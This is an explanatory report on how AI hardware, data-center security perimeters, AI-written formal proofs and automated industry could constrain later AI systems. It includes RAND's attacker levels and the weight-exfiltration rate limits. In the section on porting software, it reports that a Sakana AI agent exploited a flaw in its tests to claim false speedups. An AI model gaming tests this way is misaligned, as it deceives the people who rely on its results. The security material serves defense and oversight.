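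In at least one case, however, Google changed its hardware to suit the models. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, meaning that they contain many specialised parts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. When these parts are spread across chips, any chip may need to send data to any other. Earlier TPUs were poor at this because each chip connected only to its neighbours. In a group of 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, with the ends of each row joined, a message might have to cross 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 links. Developers adopted mixtures of experts anyway. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes how Google then gave its new TPU 8i a different network, in which a message crosses at most seven links.

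Nvidia's networks already suited mixtures of experts better, so this case may only show that one company's hardware can have more influence than another's. Still, the design spread despite its poor fit with TPUs, and even Google adopted it. The evidence that hardware has kept a better type of model from succeeding is much weaker. As with nuclear reactors, such evidence is hard to collect because few developers will pay to train a neglected design at full scale just to learn whether it is better.

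### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip is a Google system that arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. It uses reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error against a score. A good arrangement needs less wiring. Google first described the method in 2020 and published a paper on it in *Nature* in 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google said the system saved thousands of hours of human work on each TPU generation. Google has since used it on its Axion general-purpose processors. The chip company MediaTek has extended the technique for its own chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

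Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing tools. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared the code Google had released with several alternatives. One was an improved version of simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones to keep. They also released new test designs so that others could repeat the comparison.

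Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, reviewed two separate evaluations and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and was slower. No reinforcement learning method finished in the top five of an open contest in 2023. A later version of his analysis, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, adds that the *Nature* paper left out important steps and most of the data needed to reproduce its results.

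Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, objected in a published reply that critics had not first trained the system on other chips, as Google does. Cheng and colleagues have since extended their study to cover such training. But Google did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked for them.

Google seems to use AlphaChip in designing its TPUs, but outsiders can't tell whether it improves the chips. If simulated annealing would have produced equally good layouts, then AI has taken part in the design without changing the hardware that later AI systems inherit.

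### AlphaEvolve's small, measurable gains

AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025, has a stronger record. It uses Gemini to write variations on a program, and an automated test runs and scores each one. The best versions go back to Gemini as the starting point for another round. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that this works best where engineers can measure progress precisely, as with a program's speed.

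Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. That is equivalent to adding about one machine for every 140, without having to build or power it. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the code accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so no improvement to that code alone could have saved more than that.

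AlphaEvolve has also changed the chips themselves. By May 2026 it had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that engineers had put one of its circuits into the next generation of TPUs even though the design was counterintuitive. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing cache, a small, fast memory, in two days, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

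Google gives no figure for how much the new circuit improves the chip. It says its TPU 8t training chip, announced in April 2026, does up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood. The published gains from AI are far smaller than that, and human engineers probably still account for most of the progress between generations.

### Chips that AI helps design elsewhere

In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) says that the chip went from initial design to *tape-out*, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, and that OpenAI's own models helped. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from when OpenAI began hiring the team and get about 16 months, which they still consider extremely fast.

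AI played a limited part in this. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI reports that AI helped engineers test possible designs and fit more computing power into the chip by improving its arithmetic circuits. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Business Insider that the models had started from components that engineers had already optimised. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post about the interview, says that the models then searched for better settings, which saved space on the chip and took weeks off the schedule.

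AI agents can do much more of the work on simple processors. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. They estimate the processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. The layout relies on a research model of a manufacturing process, so the result is a design, not a working chip.

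Two months later, their start-up, Verkor, reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that a new version had designed an AI chip in 80 hours. The company also acknowledged that the first version had needed very precise instructions and had been better at carrying out a design than at choosing one. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote, tested and improved a processor, while a human set the goals, suggested the main design ideas and decided when to stop.

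### How chips and models could reinforce each other

The feedback loop starts with today's models. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat explains that Google chose the amount of fast memory on TPU 8i to suit current reasoning models, and the network capacity for TPU 8t to suit training trillion-parameter models. Because hardware takes much longer to develop than software, engineers have to predict several years ahead what models will need, and current models are their best guide.

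When the chip arrives, the cheapest models to train and run are those like the ones its engineers designed it for, so developers have a reason to make the next model similar. Those models then help engineers design another chip. OpenAI describes much the same cycle as a benefit, because better chips lead to better models, which bring in more money for chips.

AI's help with design speeds up this loop but doesn't necessarily narrow it. An agent that can improve a circuit for transformers could probably improve one for a different type of model. The result depends on how engineers score its work. In a hypothetical case, a new circuit makes present models 10 percent faster and a promising rival type 20 percent slower. If the score counts only present models, the agent keeps the circuit. If it gives both types equal weight, the average change is −5 percent and the agent rejects it. People can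 therefore keep other types of model viable by including them in the tests, although they would give up some speed on the models they already sell.

*Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that Google is developing a chip, Frozen v2, with Gemini's architecture built into its circuits. Engineers could load new model weights, the numbers that training produces, but could not change the structure those weights fit into. The chip would reportedly do 6 to 10 times as much work per unit of power as Google's latest chips. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026) attributes the gain to doing fewer calculations and moving less data.

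A new type of model running on ordinary TPUs would then have to be 6 to 10 times more efficient than Gemini to use as little power as Gemini on the frozen chips. Google has not confirmed the project and has reportedly not decided how much of the model to fix in place. The chips would reach data centers in 2028 at the earliest. Google would keep making ordinary TPUs, so its researchers could still train a different type of model. But replacing Gemini's architecture would make the frozen chips nearly worthless, which would give Google a strong reason to keep the architecture.

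### Three ways the loop can break

Frequent new chips give engineers more chances to change direction. Google introduced four TPU systems in 2026 alone (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*), although older chips can stay in use for several years. But a new chip can also be harder for a model to use fully. Attention heads 128 wide filled the older grid completely but fit poorly once Google doubled the grid's width. Frequent releases help a new type of model only if engineers have that type in mind when they design the chips.

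A second way around the limits of existing chips is to write new software, which can let TPUs run many kinds of model. Qwen3.5 is a useful test because much of it replaces ordinary attention with a method that keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a record of every earlier word. Google reports that its engineers reused existing software for the familiar parts and wrote new programs for the rest. Their work made Qwen3.5 about 3.1 times faster at tasks that mostly involve writing text and 4.7 times faster at tasks that mostly involve reading it.

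This shows that TPUs can accommodate a new idea, but also how the hardware lottery works. Before that tuning, the model ran at no more than about a third of its eventual speed. A small research group without Google's engineers might have tried the same idea, seen how slowly it ran and given up.

Third, a rival type of model could get its own chip. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a special chip would halve the cost of running the model and that designing it costs $500 million. The chip pays for itself only if the developer would otherwise spend more than $1 billion on running the model. If AI cut the design cost to $100 million, the threshold would fall to $200 million. Li (2026), who works at the start-up Nova Silicon, hopes for this kind of change and argues in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* that autonomous design could supply custom chips for different model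 structures.

Jalapeño shows that a newcomer can produce a competitive chip. In OpenAI's tests, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems used for comparison. But OpenAI built it for the kind of language model that already dominates, and had enormous demand to justify the cost. A new type of model would first have to attract that demand while running on chips that suit its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Jalapeño isn't meant for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia.

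### Using AI to move software between chips

AI may reduce dependence on existing hardware more by rewriting software than by designing chips. For years, one of the main reasons to stay with Nvidia was that developers had so much code that worked only with CUDA, its programming system. If AI can translate that code cheaply, switching becomes easier for everyone. Patel thinks this has already removed part of Nvidia's advantage, and that large AI companies can now choose the best hardware and have AI write much of the software for it.

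Using its coding agent, Codex, an OpenAI team got three models that were not in the original plan running well on the company's Jalapeño chip within two months. For selected parts of gpt-oss, the AI-written code was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. OpenAI did not give the same job to a team without AI, so these figures don't show how much time the agent saved. Its engineers had also designed the chip to be easy for AI to program, so an older chip might be harder.

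Some attempts have gone badly. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that an AI agent had made programs for Nvidia chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that some of the code was slower, and the company acknowledged that the agent had exploited a flaw in the tests. Later that year Google described moving its ordinary software from conventional processors to its own Axion chips. In a trial on past code changes, its AI agent fixed failing programs only about 30 percent of the time. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, but they still need tests that reliably catch wrong answers.

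Software was often a small part of the cost of switching chips even before AI took over much of the programming. Ibarra and colleagues say that preparing Qwen3.5 for Google's new TPU software took hundreds of engineering hours. Even 900 hours at $500 an hour would cost only $450,000, a small fraction of the price of a large cluster of chips. The harder problem was a shortage of people with the skills, which AI agents could relieve. Google has also made switching easier, since TPUs now work directly with PyTorch, which most AI researchers already use.

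But translating the software doesn't change the dimensions of a trained model. If its heads are 64 wide, they still fill only a quarter of Ironwood's grid, and a developer who wants wider ones usually has to retrain it. Programming can recover some losses. Google's engineers found that some models were wasting half the space in the memory that stores earlier words. By rearranging the data, they doubled the usable space and increased output under heavy load by 16.5 percent. An AI agent could probably find many such improvements, but a model designed for the chip would not need them.

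Large developers can avoid depending on one type of chip by paying for several. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, according to Ibarra and colleagues, and Patel says that it trains mostly on TPUs but serves its users mainly from Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. In August 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was also looking into designing its own chips. Smaller companies often start from a model that someone else published, and most such models have dimensions that suit Nvidia's chips. Even if an AI agent could rewrite all their software for TPUs, these companies may still find it cheaper to rent Nvidia's chips.

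## Security perimeters around AI data centers

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. Developers therefore surround the machines that hold the weights with a *security perimeter* of physical, hardware, software and staffing barriers against thieves and saboteurs. Some of these barriers are as hard to change as a power line, so later AI systems will have to work inside them.

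People build nearly all of the security perimeter around AI data centers. Software is a partial exception, because in 2026 AI systems wrote mathematical proofs that some widely used programs are free of certain flaws. The evidence on those proofs comes from completed projects, while the evidence on the rest of the perimeter comes mainly from draft standards and interviews, since operators keep their defenses secret.

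### A scale of attackers

The usual way to rate a perimeter comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to an armed break-in, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
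|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers. The standard sets out what a site would need to resist a level 5 attacker. They compare such an attacker to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation.

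RAND's scale covers theft, but sabotage can cost much less. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a visit to an AI data center with former special forces soldiers. One of them estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the site, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take six months to a year. These figures are hard to check because most of the report's sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris want the US government to take a much larger part in protecting AI.

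A perimeter also protects weights better than it protects ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research techniques exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal one.

### From the fence to the chip

The draft standard places every machine with a network path to the weights in a *Red Zone*, an enclosure that follows US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold classified information. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. They also block radio signals, because a spy can sometimes recover information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power.

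The AI chips have to protect the model even from the computers that control them. Data reaches each chip encrypted, and only that chip can decrypt it. Each chip also carries a secret key that it uses to prove which chip it is and what software it is running.

The network inside the Red Zone has no connection to the internet. The weights stay in an even more isolated part, the *weight enclave*, where a hardware device limits how fast data can leave. Programs can run there only after they have been tested and cryptographically signed.

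Staff fall into five tiers, each with stricter background checks and monitoring than the one below. Only people in the highest tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and they must always be in pairs. The operator keeps a list of its suppliers, inspects what they deliver and makes them impose the same rules on their subcontractors.

### How close developers are

Developers don't publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a 2025 talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. Still, it is fairly clear that none had reached level 5 by 2026. The SL5 Task Force, which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have advised, hopes only to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also fall short of the draft standard, so a developer that uses them can't meet it by hiring better guards. The chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their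 protection, and that protection isn't designed to withstand physical attack.

Level 4 is harder to judge. An expert who works with the leading developers told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that reaching it would take at least one and a half to two years and a massive investment. A developer that began in April 2025 would have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest, so most are probably still below level 4.

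Common standards are also new. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put three on the agenda of a July workshop: the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework. Soon afterwards it released a first draft of its own guidance, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company that starts building a data center today has to guess which requirements will still apply when it opens.

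### What an owner can add later

Some protections are cheap to add at any time, but others depend on decisions that architects and chip designers make years before anyone uses the site. The table uses estimates from Harris and Harris, except for the chips, where it follows Thiergart and colleagues.

| Protection | Can an existing site add it? | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers against the cheapest sabotage | Yes | Simple, cheap additions |
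| Level 4 as a whole | Probably | At least 1.5 to 2 years |
| Radio shielding for the whole building | Probably not | A new building, which can take well over a year |
| Security features in AI chips | Only by replacing the chips | Years of development |
| Parts from trusted factories | Only once those factories exist | Years |

Several of Harris and Harris's sources think that moving from level 4 to level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Nobody has published a reliable price, but invented numbers can illustrate how an owner might decide. Suppose that designing level 5 protection into a new building adds $500 million, while replacing an unprotected building later would cost $5 billion. Paying early makes sense if the chance of needing level 5 is above 10 percent, even ignoring the cost of delay. But the standard is still a draft, and if the early design has only an even chance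 of meeting the final rules, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

A mistake in the chips should do less lasting harm than a mistake in the building, because owners replace their chips every few years. They still have to tell the chip designers what they want before tape-out. If AI continues to shorten chip design, as OpenAI's experience with Jalapeño suggests it can, owners won't have to wait as long for the next opportunity.

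### Fewer sites and fewer suppliers

Each weight enclave has to fit inside one facility, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. A developer with three secure 400-megawatt sites could not easily join them to train one model. It would need a single large site with enough power and a building that met the standard, so a grid connection like Abilene's would be of little use on its own. Whoever finished the first such site might have the only place where a later system could train at level 5, until a competitor built another.

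This constraint is weaker for a model that has finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could already use proven technology to build level 5 sites for running models. Thiergart and colleagues also treat the limit on joining sites as an open question. If engineers can show that encrypted long-distance links are safe against state hackers, or that training can work with couriers carrying drives between sites, the number of usable sites will grow.

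Some parts already have few suppliers. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's *baseboard management controllers*, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. Their deep access to the machine makes them attractive to spies. Harris and Harris also report that most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that a saboteur could exploit, and that moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

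A list of approved suppliers could make this concentration worse. A company that has passed inspection for one site is a safer choice for the next, and each sale helps it pay for further inspections. Because of these increasing returns, a newcomer with a better product might struggle to get its first order.

The draft standard partly counters this by calling for several suppliers wherever possible. For example, each encrypted link between buildings must pass through two devices from different companies, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Harris and Harris suggest that the government promise to buy a simple, easily inspected replacement for ASPEED's chips, to give a new supplier a reason to enter the market.

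### A narrow way out

The limit on outgoing data rests on the fact that a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and the developer wants a thief to need at least two years to remove them, even with the whole link to himself. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so the limit is

2 trillion bytes ÷ 63 million seconds ≈ 32,000 bytes per second.

A 300-word answer takes up about 1,800 bytes, so the link can carry about 18 answers a second, or 1.5 million a day. That is plenty for a research laboratory but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

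Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can do most AI research, a developer will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A perimeter designed for internal research, like the one they have in mind, would give the developer another reason not to sell access, and the public might be left with weaker models that run outside the perimeter.

The developer can make better use of the link by sending only the model's final answers, not its intermediate reasoning, or by doing more work inside the enclave. It could also raise the link's limit, since replacing a device at the edge of the network is much easier than rebuilding a wall. But a later system might require a lower limit. If an equally capable model were a tenth of the size, a thief could steal it through the same link in 73 days.

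### Inspectors need what spies want

A safety auditor or government inspector who wants to know what a data center is computing needs much the same access as a spy. The draft requires escorts for visitors at all times, forbids wireless devices and cameras, and bars anyone from monitoring the machines over the internet. Inspectors could still enter, but they would depend on the operator to show them what they need to see.

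One alternative is to check the results from outside. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool that lets a customer verify which model answered a prompt. The proof adds 70 to 95 times the cost of the answer, so checking every answer is impractical. But if an inspector checked one answer in 1,000, without the operator being able to predict which, the extra cost would be only 7 to 9.5 percent. The tool would not reveal what else the data center was doing, such as training a new model in secret.

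The secure chips in the draft standard might help with that, because they can prove to someone outside which software they are running. Operators want this feature for their own protection, but they could share the proof with an inspector who trusts the chip's manufacturer. This would be easiest to arrange while engineers are still designing the chips and the building. Later, an inspector's equipment would have to pass the same checks as any other foreign device.

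### Why companies may build too little

These constraints are a better reason to design perimeters carefully than to omit them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will produce too little security, even though companies want to protect their property. A stolen model could help someone attack people who have no connection with its developer, and the developer wouldn't pay for that harm. Fowlie makes the same kind of argument about gas turbines.

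Security can also interrupt profitable work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the value of lost computing complicates the decision to isolate machines after a suspected attack. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the rental price Newkirk and colleagues used, shutting down 100,000 chips for a day costs about $5.8 million. An operator that gets many false alarms will be tempted to keep the machines running.

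Theft of a model is irreversible, which is the strongest reason to risk too much security. An owner can later widen a data link or approve another supplier, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. A government that wanted developers to slow down would also achieve less if a rival already had a stolen copy. This favors strict limits that people can relax later, and more caution about permanent features, such as a building with no provision for inspectors.

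### Security proofs that Claude wrote

The computers in a shielded building still run software, and one flaw in it may give an attacker control of a machine. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every permitted input. Until recently, it took too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programs use for tasks such as reading files. A secure site needs this kind of assurance for the code it admits, and RAND's design for running models includes formal methods, though Anthropic did not choose the libraries for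 a particular data center.

The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to check whether it crashes. These tests can't cover every input, because even an 8-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, which would take more than 580,000 years to try at a million per second. A proof can cover all of them at once because it is based on what each instruction does.

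According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Memory-safety errors matter most for a perimeter, because attackers often use them to run their own code. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to fix some before it could prove anything.

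*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That is roughly 750,000 lines for each test program. Nobody could read them all, but nobody needs to, because a much smaller program called Rocq checks every step.

People have to trust the statement that Claude proved and the assumptions behind it. The proofs assume that a mathematical model correctly describes RISC-V processors and the Linux operating system. They cover only particular ways of calling each library, with one thread running at a time. They don't show that the program does what its users want, so a program could pass the no-crash test and still send the model weights to the wrong address.

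Most data center servers use x86 or Arm processors, so the RISC-V proofs don't directly cover the code those servers run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an end-to-end proof for a program on x86. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging software as it runs on Arm. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions and assumptions that people have to trust.

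Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and modeling the system correctly. In one dispute over cryptographic software, for example, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its formally verified code. Users who hear that software is "verified" may assume the proof covers more than it does.

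### When a later system changes the code

A proof about compiled code applies only to that exact code. If a later AI system adds a feature, or an engineer compiles the program with a newer tool, the old proof doesn't cover the new code. Someone has to repair the proof, write a new one, or use the code without one.

Leaving the code alone would keep the proof valid, but software rarely stays safe for long without changes. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an Anthropic model found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91 percent, yet by late May 2026 the projects had adopted only 97 fixes. Proofs would rule out some of these flaws in advance, but the rest would still need repairs, and each repair could require a new proof.

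Relying on machine-checked proofs could tie a site to the AI company whose model wrote them. *libshrincs* (2026), a post about a cryptographic library with a machine-checked proof, warns against relying on one company's proprietary model to maintain the proofs of software in real use. Its author had not yet tested whether models with public weights could maintain them. If they can't, an owner who wants to change AI supplier may have to delay security updates or give up the guarantee the proofs provide.

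A more capable system will probably make this easier, because it could write new proofs from scratch, and Rocq or a similar program could check them regardless of which model wrote them. For Signal, it could discard all 6.5 million lines of proof and keep the 26,000 lines of definitions and assumptions. If it also changed those, people would have to examine them again, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would still pass the check.

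## A model of factories that build factories

People still build almost all the infrastructure that AI systems use. If machines could build it themselves, they might replace what earlier AI systems left so quickly that the old infrastructure would hardly matter. Whether they could do so depends on how quickly factories can build more factories, which a 2026 economic model estimates from records of American industry. In the model, machines under AI control build everything. Nobody has observed such an economy, so the evidence about it comes from modeling, although a few factories already use robots to make robots or AI hardware.

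### Robots that already build robots

IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where FANUC, one of the largest makers of industrial robots, has used robots to assemble other robots around the clock since 2001. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that for now the robots there only assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, although Gasgoo's headline mentions "robots making robots".

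Robots also help build AI hardware. Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai (Foxconn) use them for critical steps in assembling racks of AI chips. The companies say these steps now succeed more often (Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026)).

All three examples are mostly about assembly, which comes near the end of a long supply chain. *Full automation* means that machines do all the work of production, including building more machines. It would require automating the mines, smelters, chip factories and construction sites as well, and no supply chain for AI hardware was close to that in 2026.

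### Three stages of industrial growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the path to very fast industrial growth into three stages. They expect this growth to start only after AI has taken over much of the thinking work, because physical tasks have less training data and a company can copy a program much faster than it can copy a factory.

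In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A factory worker might wear a camera and microphone and get constant advice from an AI system. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, then triple it by making firms better run. Output would double again as people moved into manual work after AI took their office jobs. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about ten. The estimate is rough because the best firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment or products, which advice alone can't supply. People would do this work mostly in existing factories, so inherited equipment would matter a great deal.

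In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think it could double in about a year once robots can do all physical work. One of their calculations starts from American manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 of value a year for each $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. Better management by AI could shorten that time. Robots would also get cheaper as factories gained experience, and the growth rate might double after one to five more doublings.

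The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from the atomic scale upward. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that these machines might double in days or weeks, because small things generally take less time to copy, and fruit flies can double their numbers in days. This is much more speculative than the second stage. Unlike flies, which only have to make more flies, these machines would have to be able to build everything a modern economy uses.

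### What each industry buys from the others

The 2026 model covers the second stage. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, described it in a series of posts on the LessWrong forum under the username djbinder, and later in a shorter article. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes full automation but no other new technology. Robots and AI systems replace the workers, and every industry otherwise uses its 2017 techniques.

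The data come from *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminum, for example, cover the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which divide the economy into about 400 industries, along with data on the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

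These tables make it possible to calculate a maximum self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest that all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this.

This example uses invented numbers for a tiny economy that makes only machines and electricity. A machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year and uses half a unit of electricity. A machine in a power plant generates half a unit a year. If the economy has 200 machines and divides them evenly, the workshops build 100 new ones a year, so it grows by 50 percent. If 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, it grows by 45 percent. An even split gives the fastest growth, because putting more machines in the workshops would leave some idle for lack of electricity, and putting more in the power plants would generate electricity that the workshops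 couldn't use.

The full model solves the same problem for every industry at once:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + g × capital needed to produce that output

Here g is the growth rate, and the solution is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

If robots and AI cost nothing, g is 0.61 a year. Counting the cost of robots and computing lowers it to 0.56. Because this growth compounds continuously, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.2 years. A similar calculation for other rich countries gives comparable results.

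Robots lower the rate so little because they would be cheap compared with the work they do. A $30,000 robot working around the clock and replacing $30-an-hour labor pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would take just over two years to double. That is a larger effect than Binder's article suggests, but growth would still be far faster than today's.

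Longer operating hours raise g to 0.79. At one robot every ten minutes, for example, UBTECH's line can make 10,000 robots in about 1,670 hours, or roughly a fifth of a year. If it ran nonstop all year and suppliers could keep up, it would make more than 52,000.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is useless without people to work in it. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces what has worn out. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would have a reason to reinvest far more. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

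### How soon output would double

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. A simple calculation shows how long the change might take. Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year and investors put a share s of this into a new, fully automated sector. The sector's capital, K, also grows at the rate g because it reinvests everything it makes:

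dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing, then after t years

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the new sector can produce as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output takes v units of capital, this happens when K = vY. Substituting vY for K and solving for time gives

T = ln(1 + gv/s) / g.

In the United States, about 13 percent of output currently goes into physical capital, so s is about 0.13, and v is about 3. With g = 0.56, gv/s is 12.9, the natural logarithm of 1 + gv/s is 2.63, and T is about 4.7 years.

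The result depends more on how fast the sector copies itself than on how much money investors put in. Halving s raises T to 5.9 years, while halving g raises it to 7.2. Even if s were only 0.1 percent, T would be about 13 years.

These inputs are slightly inconsistent. A sector that grows at 0.56 a year by reinvesting its own output can need at most 1/0.56, or about 1.8, units of capital for each unit of output. The figure of 3 is an average for today's economy, which has a lot of capital in things like housing. With v = 1.8, T falls to 3.9 years. Either way, the first doubling takes several years.

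A more detailed version follows 71 industries separately and keeps people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes little of them compared with what fast growth needs. Among the important industries, power supply takes longest to double because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital.

| Assumptions | Years until power supply doubles | Until it is 4 times as large | Until it is 8 times as large |
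|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI, present operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Realistic robot and AI costs, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Realistic costs, factories running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In each case, the second doubling takes less than two years, and the third is faster still.

These times assume that a plant starts work as soon as somebody pays for it. An average construction delay of about four to six months would raise the shortest time in the table from 2.4 years to roughly 4. If the delay were half a year and the economy reinvested only half its output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30 percent reinvested, the first would take 6.7 years.

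Taking apart what already exists would hardly help. The United States has about $50 trillion worth of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, and one version of the model allows planners to demolish some of them and reuse the parts. This saves a few months at most, even if planners recover an unrealistically large share. People still need most of these assets, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. Automated industry would therefore probably grow up beside the old infrastructure and leave most of it in place.

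The old machine tools would be in great demand at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. AI developers are already doing something similar with gas turbines.

### Why the starting mix stops mattering

The *turnpike theorem*, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described in 1958, explains why the later doublings are faster. On a long journey, it is often quickest to drive to the highway, stay on it for most of the trip and leave it near the destination. Similarly, a planner with enough time should first move the economy toward the mix of goods that grows fastest, whatever the economy is eventually meant to produce. Someone who wants a huge number of shoes in twenty years should start by building machines and power plants, and switch to shoes near the end.

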